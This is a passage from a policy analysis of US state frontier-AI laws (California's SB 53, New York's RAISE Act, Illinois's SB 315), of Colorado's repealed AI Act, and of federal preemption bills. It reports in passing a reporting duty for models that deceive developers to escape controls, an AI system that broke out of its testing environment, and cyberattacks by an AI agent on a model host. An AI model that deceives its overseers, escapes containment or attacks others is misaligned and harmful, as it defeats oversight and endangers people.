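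A dataset of adoption dates would show none of this. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, call New York's rewrite a rapid example of the "Sacramento effect". The label fits the law's wording, but the New York legislature had decided to regulate frontier developers before California had a law to follow.

### What Illinois copied and what it added

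Illinois is better evidence of California's influence, since its legislators had not passed a frontier bill before SB 53. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026 and the General Assembly completed its passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and the House vote was unanimous, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

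Supporters were open about the bill's origins, and even the opposition party's announcement, Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), describes it as modelled on California's and New York's laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definitions, its two thresholds and the ten topics of the safety framework from SB 53, often word for word. The 72-hour deadline, the ownership statements, the fees and the fines of $1 million and $3 million match New York's final law.

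The Illinois law's protections for staff also come from California. SB 53 contains the same anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates, in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless presents the channel as an Illinois improvement on California.

Illinois's main addition was the audit. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed its safety framework and met the law's other transparency duties. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must explain any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the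 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The Illinois audit clause resembles the one New York dropped. Both give a new large developer 90 days before the duty begins, cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and require the lead auditor's signature. The wording of this clause, the most valuable part of the Illinois law, therefore probably comes from the New York draft, which never became law, or from an older source. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, also required audits. A study that compared only enacted laws would miss the similarity to the New York draft.

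*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audit checks only whether a company does what it promised, not whether the promises are good enough. Some companies' frameworks are too vague to check, with phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky.

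Opponents thought even this went too far. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Other trade groups argued that there were no certified auditors or agreed methods yet. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop both, and that the requirement will encourage people to do so. That seems plausible, although the first few audits could be little more than paperwork.

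The source of the Illinois law's wording is clearer than whether Illinois would have acted without California. According to the California Legislature, the Secure AI Project, where Wisor is policy director, was one of the groups that sponsored SB 53. A group with a model bill and staff to promote it might have gone to Illinois even if California had turned it down. Illinois politicians also said they were acting because Congress had not, a reason that would have applied without SB 53.

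On the other hand, SB 53 probably weakened opposition to the Illinois law. OpenAI had fought similar bills but endorsed this one, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by a group that represents startups. Anthropic endorsed it too. A company that already has to publish a framework for California loses little if Illinois requires the same one, and it gains if Illinois doesn't require something different. But this also means that the provisions that were easiest to pass add the least to what California already requires.

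### The bills that did not become laws

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that at least a dozen states were considering rules for frontier models by early 2026. A count of SB 53's spread should include all of them, although most people discussing the law's influence mention only New York and Illinois.

Connecticut's SB 5, adopted in 2026, should count as at most a partial copy of SB 53. According to Engine, it regulates frontier developers alongside chatbots and children's online safety, and sets up a scheme for testing AI products under lighter rules. But Engine and Davis Wright Tremaine both still count Illinois as only the third state with frontier safety legislation. Connecticut had also tried and failed in two earlier sessions to pass a broader AI law, so it had its own reasons to pass something.

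Five other states had frontier bills early in 2026:

| State | Bill | How it compares with the enacted laws |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | S. 2630 | Reproduces California's text |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Closer to New York's original bill, with outside audits |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Adds transparency duties to protect children |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Adds transparency duties to protect children |
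| Utah | H.B. 286 | Adds transparency duties to protect children |

None of the five states had enacted a comprehensive frontier law when Illinois became the third state to do so in July 2026. Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah normally finish their sessions by the spring, so their bills had very probably died, but Massachusetts and Michigan have longer sessions. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), published on 1 December, summarises a technology trade association's review of the year's state legislation. The review includes Massachusetts among the states most active on AI rules but lists only Illinois as having passed an audit law for frontier developers.

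Of at least a dozen states, one passed a full frontier law in the first session after SB 53, or two counting Connecticut. This is a normal start, since the typical recent policy in DellaVigna and Kim's data took ten years to reach between 11 and 20 states. The party pattern they found also roughly holds, since Democrats control the government in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Massachusetts is an exception, because Democrats control it too and its bill was the closest copy, but it did not pass a full frontier law that session.

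One state can follow a text that another has since abandoned. Michigan's bill, for example, is closer to the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it than to the version Hochul negotiated. If Michigan enacts the bill, California shouldn't automatically get the credit.

### How much a second or third law adds

The three state laws overlap heavily because they bind nearly the same companies. ASIS International names Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that RAISE would bind. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* charts large models against the 10^26 threshold, and the ones it labels come from those three companies plus Meta and xAI. None of these companies trains a separate model for New York. When one of them publishes a framework or model report for California, anyone can read it on the company's website.

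| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, on the same topics | Yes, on the same topics |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
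| Ownership statement and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose that in 2028 a company loses control of a model and someone is injured. SB 53 gives the company 15 days to tell the authorities. New York's law requires a report within 72 hours, so one government learns of the incident up to 12 days sooner and can pass the report on to others. Illinois has the same deadline as New York, so its law adds a third government that must be told but doesn't make the first report any faster. If the company has also ignored its own framework, three attorneys general can sue instead of one. The maximum fines for a first violation in each state add up to $3 million, only 0.6% of revenue for a company at the threshold.

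The audit is different because no other state law requires it. An auditor might discover that the company had been ignoring its framework for a year before the incident. That could help people everywhere, since the company would probably fix the problem for all its users, not just those in Illinois.

Some comparisons of the laws make them look more different than they are. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's thresholds as $100 million in computing costs and 100 people. Those thresholds are from the June 2025 bill, and the rewrite replaced them.

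A near copy of a law still has value as insurance in case the original is struck down or repealed. SB 53 isn't explicitly limited to California, so someone might challenge it for regulating business in other states. RAISE covers only models with some connection to New York, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* argues that this makes it more likely to survive such a challenge. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a court strikes down SB 53 and leaves RAISE standing. RAISE would then be worth a tenth of SB 53's value on this ground alone, or one of the two units it adds in the example above. The same reasoning applies to the chance that California repeals SB 53. RAISE offers little protection against federal preemption, though, because Congress could override all three laws at once.

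California, New York and Illinois all let a developer meet some of its duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require outside audits at least as strict as the state's own. This would stop a company from using a weaker federal rule to avoid the audit, though Congress could still preempt the law.

These judgements allow a rough estimate for Illinois. Suppose there is an even chance that SB 53 influenced the state, that any influence brought its law forward by three years out of ten, and that the law adds 30% as much per year as SB 53 itself does, mostly through audits. The Illinois law then adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 to California's multiplier. With the 1.06 from the New York example, the multiplier is about 1.1, whereas counting adopters would give 3. The multiplier falls to about 0.9 if there was a 50% chance that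 New York would have enacted its June bill, and rises to a little over 1.2 if there was no chance.

### Do three states make a national standard?

Many people involved in these laws would say this estimate overlooks that laws in three large states together set a national standard, rather than being an experiment as one state's law would be. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states have about 40% of the US AI market, though only about 20% of the population. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard. An OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel", and the company describes the approach as a kind of reverse federalism.

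In his signing statement, California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The market-share argument is weaker than it looks because no leading AI company was likely to give up the California market. Most major developers are based there. They had to publish safety frameworks from January 2026, a year before either of the other laws would apply. If there is a national standard of disclosure, California had mostly created it by then, so it should be counted as part of SB 53's own effect.

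The number of states could matter more for two reasons. First, a court might read SB 53 narrowly. Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that the state's laws don't apply outside its borders, although Morrison Foerster thinks SB 53 may. If the courts confined it to conduct in California, the New York and Illinois laws would add more. Second, three states with a common template may influence Congress more than one state could. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the California and New York laws could become reference points for a federal law. A federal law on this template, with audits, would be worth far more than another state copy, but one that overrode the state laws without replacing them would have negative value.

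Trade groups dispute that there is a common standard. Jones describes increasingly fragmented requirements, with different definitions and duties in each state. That is a fair complaint about AI legislation as a whole, since states have passed quite different rules on chatbots and health insurance, but it is much less true of these three laws. A frontier developer still has to deal with three agencies, two ownership statements and one audit. A full estimate should subtract those costs, though they are probably small for companies with revenue above $500 million. Engine worries more about startups that build on frontier models, but using someone else's model doesn't make a startup a frontier developer under these laws.

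Both sides are arguing mostly about what the laws require, and little public evidence yet shows what companies have changed. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is a change in lobbying, not in safety practice. Published frameworks are also weak evidence of change, because the major developers had them before SB 53.

Official evidence will come slowly. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The summaries will be anonymous, and a count of incidents can't show how many there would have been without the law. The count could rise because companies report more, as may have happened with identity theft after breach notification laws.

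The text of companies' safety frameworks would be better evidence of whether SB 53 changed behaviour. If it did, a company that once wrote that it "may" consult outside experts should now say when it will, or a developer with no framework should have published one just before January 2026. From 2028, the Illinois audits should show whether companies follow their frameworks. Even a clear improvement wouldn't be due entirely to SB 53, because the EU's Code of Practice calls for similar documents from many of the same companies.

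## The Colorado AI Act: a first law that others declined and Colorado replaced

The Colorado AI Act was the first broad AI law in any American state, but unlike SB 53, it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 and signed its replacement in May 2026, about seven weeks before companies had to comply with the original. In between, AI bills appeared in many other legislatures. Anyone who counted those bills as the law's spread would have multiplied an effect that turned out to be close to zero.

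### What the 2024 act required

SB 24-205 dealt with discrimination by software rather than the catastrophic risks in SB 53. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The duty applied to high-risk systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire or lend to them.

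A company that used software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and check every year that the system wasn't discriminating. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. A company that did all this would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

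The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved two months earlier, sorts AI systems by use and puts most of its duties on high-risk ones. Colorado borrowed that category and the distinction between building a system and deploying it, but applied them mainly to discrimination. This makes it harder to tell how much credit Colorado deserves for later bills. As drafted, the Virginia bill discussed below exempted systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task" or to improve the result of a finished human activity. The EU act has the same exemptions in nearly the same words, so some of what looks like Colorado's influence on Virginia may be Europe's.

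### Bills in other states

Virginia came closest to following Colorado. Its legislature passed HB 2094, which set similar duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems, on 20 February 2025. The Senate vote was 21 to 19, according to IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) describes the bill as friendlier to industry than Colorado's act, with narrower definitions. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, and the House let the veto stand on 2 April, as Plural (2025) records. Some consumer advocates did not regret the bill's defeat, and EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) says loopholes would have made the bill almost meaningless.

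Connecticut's Senate passed a broad AI bill in 2024, but the governor threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. A second broad bill failed similarly in 2025, before the state settled on SB 5 in 2026. New York's S 1169, a 2025 bill, went further than Colorado's act by requiring independent audits and letting individuals sue. It had not become law by February 2026, when Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed as enacted a much narrower New York measure on how state and local bodies use automated employment tools.

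At the time of the Virginia veto, Ogletree Deakins counted twenty states with pending bills on private companies' use of AI. These bills may not all have resembled Colorado's act, and none would protect anyone unless it became law.

### How Colorado came to replace its own law

Polis signed the act "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, which also reported that the act could give other states a framework to emulate. Legislators had passed it on the last day of the session, four weeks after its introduction. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by legislative staff, reports that several task forces then worked on changes. Legislators had still not agreed on a new version at a special session in August 2025, so they moved the start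 date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, asked a federal court to block the act. It made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*, 2026). The federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

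Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed to a pause. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes him as "already skeptical of the Act". On 27 April the court barred Weiser from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed that session, until it had ruled on a preliminary injunction. The bar covers any violation that occurs up to 14 days after that ruling. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to request the injunction, and the docket showed no such request by 16 November.

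Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the court's order. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Legislators had been trying to revise the act for two years and their own deadline was only weeks away, though the lawsuit may have hurried them.

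### Did Colorado's troubles put other states off?

Research on policy failure makes it plausible that they did. Volden (2016) found that states abandon laws that failed elsewhere. Matthews and Boehmke also cite Lowry (2005), who found that policy reversals spread more slowly than first adoptions, and in a more national pattern.

Neither finding fits Colorado neatly, because other states never had such a law to abandon. Since the act never took effect, they could learn only that it was hard to keep, not whether it worked. If reversals spread slowly, any effect of the May 2026 repeal would barely show yet.

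The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. Connecticut's first bill died on 8 May 2024, the day Colorado's legislature passed its act. Virginia's veto came five months before Colorado postponed its start date. Polis's reservations were public by the time of the veto, but *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) never mentions Colorado. It objects to the burden on startups and says that existing laws protect consumers. A governor needn't give every reason for a veto, so the missing mention of Colorado is weak evidence.

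Industry opposition explains the early failures at least as well, and it predates Colorado's act. The day before that act passed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto it, complaining that nobody had properly analysed how it fitted with existing law. The Chamber repeated the complaint about Virginia's bill in a letter to Youngkin the day before that bill passed (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025).

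Federal pressure better explains what happened in 2026. Virginia had a new governor, and the sponsor of HB 2094 planned to bring back a smaller version for health care, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. But legislators shelved or scrapped most of that year's AI bills. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported that the sponsors of rejected bills mainly blamed President Trump's executive order, which threatened the broadband funding of states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia's share was nearly $1.5 billion. Cliff Hayes, who chaired the committee that stopped many of the bills, also said it was "not always the greatest thing to be first", which could reflect Colorado's experience, though he was talking about AI bills in general.

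So negative diffusion from Colorado is possible but probably small. A one in ten chance that Colorado's troubles stopped another state from passing a law seems about right. They may have had more effect on how other states worded their bills, since Virginia's narrower definitions look like a response to complaints about Colorado's act.

### What the replacement is worth

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as shifting focus from the technology to its outcomes. The sponsors also called the law progress, and one of them said in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) that Colorado was "leading the way". The new law is clearly a retreat from the 2024 act, though it is still a gain over having no law.

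| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
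| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

If a landlord's software rejects someone because it has matched them with another person's eviction record, the new law requires the landlord to explain the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can then have the record corrected and ask a person to reconsider. This helps the applicant, but nobody can tell from one rejection that a system turns down more women than men. The impact assessments and yearly reviews that might have found this are gone. Ordinary discrimination law remains, and the new statute divides fault under it between developers and deployers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that Colorado's privacy law already lets people opt out of some automated profiling, which leaves less for the replacement to add.

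California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but only partly overlap with Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's rules apply when software makes a decision without human involvement, and only to businesses that are above certain sizes or trade heavily in data. Colorado's law applies to businesses of any size and covers software that only influences a decision. An employer whose managers seriously review each ranking before choosing could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's rules.

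Enforcement may be light at first, even once the court allows it. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. Weiser's department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least twelve months before the rules apply. Business groups evidently expect the law to cost them something.

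Colorado probably passed the replacement because of the 2024 act. Companies had a strong reason to accept a weaker law when a stricter one was due to take effect on 30 June, and it is hard to see 34 of 35 senators voting for any AI law without that deadline. The accounting used here counts this as part of the 2024 act's own effect, because that definition holds other governments' choices fixed but not Colorado's. The original duties had an own effect of zero, so the own effect of passing the act was whatever the replacement achieves sooner than Colorado would have managed without the 2024 act.

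### How long policy changes last

Two years is a short time for a law to last. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as zdgroff, studied more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900 and decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance largely decides votes that close, so comparing policies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed shows the effect of passing a policy.

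After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed passed in the following years or decades, but then the number levelled off. A gap of about 40 points over a century amounts to roughly 40 extra years of the policy, and the gap is wider early on.

Freitas-Groff says organisations usually credit a successful campaign with about five extra years, which these results suggest is far too low. One reader objected that a short period can account for benefits that fade. Freitas-Groff accepted that the two assumptions depend on each other, but would still use 50 to 100 years for most issues.

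By that standard, the bring-forward of two or three years in the earlier examples looks much too short, and it may be for a law that passes narrowly and then drops out of the news. But contested technology laws differ in ways that the study suggests are important. Freitas-Groff attributes persistence mainly to people no longer thinking about a policy once the vote is over. In Colorado, much of the attention began with the vote. The act gave companies more than 20 months before they had to comply, and opponents used that time to fight it.

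In the data, policies that leave more room for negotiation, such as taxes, also seem to persist less, because a weaker version may pass eventually whichever side wins first. The Colorado AI Act had dozens of details to negotiate. The study also counts a policy as in place if some version of it survives, so the act might still count today, although its central duty is gone. A technology law can also remain law long after the technology has changed.

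The fact that Colorado's law came from a legislature doesn't explain this, since Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern for legislation, though in smaller samples. The results may be more useful for assessing the bills that failed. If nearly 40% of narrowly defeated policies end up in force, the bill vetoed in Virginia could still become law.

### What an estimate in May 2024 should have assumed

In May 2024, a careful analyst would have put the chance that the act took effect as written well below 100%. Nobody could have predicted xAI's lawsuit then, but the governor's letter and the long wait before the duties began were already public. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported both his wish to "fine tune the provisions" and the industry groups' opposition.

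An analyst who counted imitators would have badly overestimated the law's value. Suppose the original duties would have been worth 100 units over ten years, and each of the twenty states with pending bills had a one-in-four chance of passing a law worth as much. If the analyst credits Colorado with all of those laws, the multiplier is 1 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, and the estimate is 600 units. This estimate assumes that the original law survives. It also treats the copies' chances as independent of the original's, although the same industry groups were likely to fight them all.

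It would have been better to calculate the total for each possible fate of the act and then average the totals. The figures here are invented. If the act takes effect, the starting assumptions for a new state law are that 12 others adopt similar laws, that Colorado has a one-in-four chance of influencing each adopter, and that its influence brings a law forward by two years. Each later law adds half as much per year as Colorado's. This share is higher than for frontier laws because a rule about hiring or housing mostly protects the residents of the state that passes it. The diffusion effect is then worth three years of the original law, or 30 units.

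| What happens to the act | Chance | Own effect | Diffusion effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes effect as written | 35% | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Colorado replaces it with a weaker law | 45% | 30 | −5 | 25 |
| Colorado repeals it outright | 20% | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 48.5 | 6.25 | 54.75 |

The average total is about 55 units, less than a tenth of the estimate from counting bills, and the multiplier is 1.13. Most of the correction comes from the own effect. Even with no diffusion, an analyst who assumed the act would survive would have valued it at 100 units, about twice the average own effect.

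The second row describes what happened, but its 30 units may be too high because they assume that Colorado would otherwise have had no such law for the whole ten years. If Colorado would have passed a similar law three years later anyway, the 2024 act gets credit for only three years at 3 units each, or 9. Subtracting 5 for the states that Colorado deterred leaves 4, a multiplier of about 0.4. If the similar law would have come only one year later, the total would be −2.

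## The federal response to state AI laws

Congress could override California's SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it with one clause in a statute, or it could turn them into national rules. The value of a state law depends partly on how much it changes the chance of each outcome.

A state law can serve as a model for a federal one. It gives Congress a finished text and some evidence that companies can operate under it, and it may weaken their opposition, as SB 53 probably did in Illinois. A state law can also lead Congress to override it, because companies that dislike it ask for a single national rule. Congress might then pass a weak rule, or forbid state rules and put nothing in their place. People in this debate call a federal law a floor if states may set stricter rules, and a ceiling if they may not.

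### From a moratorium to a federal floor

| Date | Federal step | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate drops a proposed moratorium, 99 to 1 | Would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws, for ten years in the original version |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Threatens lawsuits and loss of federal funds |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations to Congress | Ask for preemption of existing and future state AI laws |
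| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft | Would bar laws on model development for three years |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Would bar state duties in three areas, with no end date |
| September 2026 | Senate talks on a bill | Would override state AI laws, but negotiators had published no text |
| 19 November 2026 | SAFE AI Act, a House outline | Would let states pass stronger laws |

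According to CSIS, the December executive order sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlines limits on funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The president can't repeal or preempt state laws alone, but the order can still have an effect, as when Virginia legislators shelved their AI bills and blamed it. The March recommendations called for Congress to preempt state laws and set a light national framework.

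Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. It combined a three-year bar on state laws with federal duties for frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned the existing floor into a federal ceiling. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

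Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by early September beyond its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

The Senate's version may be stricter. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge a block in court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

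In November, two House Democrats and a Utah Republican released the outline of a bill that would leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling it "a floor – not a ceiling". The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were asking for comments before writing the full text.

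### How the House bills compare with the state laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) found that the June draft closely tracked the state laws but left out several of their features. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores most of them.

| | Enacted state laws | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The same | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
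| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Reports when a model deceives its developer to escape controls | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statements | New York and Illinois | No | Yes |
| Audit of whether a developer follows its framework | Illinois, yearly | Every six months | Yearly |
| Outside assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate | No | Every six months | At least every six months, for very large developers |
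| Protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

As written, the July bill is stronger than any of the three state laws. Its spending test covers some companies that the states' revenue test misses. It would require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the states mostly let each company decide what to promise in its framework. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, which the Illinois audit doesn't assess.

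The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and violating either could cost $10 million a day. None of the three states has a similar power. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model on that ground, so the bill would also take some power away from the federal government.

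The standard for adequate safeguards is loose. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a quite dangerous model could pass if its economic benefits were very large. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) already contained this test in June.

The bill's effect also depends on the Commerce Department. The outside assessments begin only a year after the department licenses the first organisation able to do them. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, so the administration might be slow to license anyone. The department can raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them.

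Supporters said the July bill overrode fewer state laws. AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption", according to Capitol Releases. The bill is narrower than the June draft in the subjects it covers. It bars state duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. For example, the June draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and the July bill probably would not.

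For SB 53 and its copies, though, the July clause is worse, because the three areas it covers are most of what those laws regulate and its bar never expires. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets, which suggests that the clause applies to laws already in force, although a court might read its ban on "new substantive obligations" as sparing them. State whistleblower protections might survive, since they aren't among the three areas.

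The bill could also leave gaps in regulation. The bar on state laws would take effect on enactment, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. Until then, neither level of government could enforce a duty to publish a framework. The bar would also apply to developers of any size, although the federal duties would cover only models above the 10^26 threshold. If a smaller model proved dangerous, a state couldn't make its developer disclose how it had tested for catastrophic risks.

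### What moved Congress

Much of the federal wording clearly came from the states. Obernolte and Trahan moved their text closer to the New York and Illinois laws between June and July, and their audit clause repeats Illinois's almost word for word.

Some of that wording originally came from Washington or industry, so Congress would have had texts to borrow from even without SB 53. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in state bills to an executive order by President Biden. Anthropic published a model framework while the main state bills were under discussion, and offered it for use at the state, federal or international level. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the June draft took other provisions from earlier bipartisan bills in Congress, including one to establish the federal AI testing centre in statute.

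It is harder to say how much the state laws prompted Congress to act. The wish to override state AI laws predates all three laws. The Senate voted on the moratorium in July 2025, more than two months before California's governor signed SB 53. Companies already had hundreds of other state AI bills to complain about, so SB 53 can be responsible for only part of the later pressure for preemption.

The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026, better explains the administration's change of tone. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, and that one adviser spoke of models being "proven safe" first. The order that followed in June was voluntary. But ten days later the government blocked foreigners'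 access to two Anthropic models using export controls, a power that does not come from the state laws.

Mythos explains less about the June draft. The draft ran to 269 pages and Roll Call described it as "long-expected", so the sponsors had probably started work on it well before April. Obernolte had also co-chaired a House task force on AI that reported in December 2024.

By July the sponsors were giving both kinds of reason. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), one co-sponsor welcomes uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", and another points to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In September, after cyberattacks by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders for urgent legislation. In their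 letter, included in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), they called such incidents "warning shots".

Company lobbying could have produced both the state laws and the federal bills. OpenAI supported aligned state laws as a route to a national standard, so a federal bill that resembles them may partly reflect what the company was willing to accept at either level. The Senate talks show even less influence from the states, since none of the three enacted frontier laws contains a duty of care or a power to block releases.

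The state laws therefore deserve a good deal of credit for what the House bills require and much less for the chance that Congress passes one. If the chance of a strong federal law rose by 20 percentage points during 2026, and the state laws caused a fifth of that rise, they would get credit for 4 points.

### When a state accepts a federal rule

Some state AI laws let developers meet a state requirement by following a federal one. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by declaring that it will follow the federal rule. If it breaks that rule, it has also broken California law. New York and Illinois have similar clauses, but Illinois also requires the federal rule to include strict enough audits.

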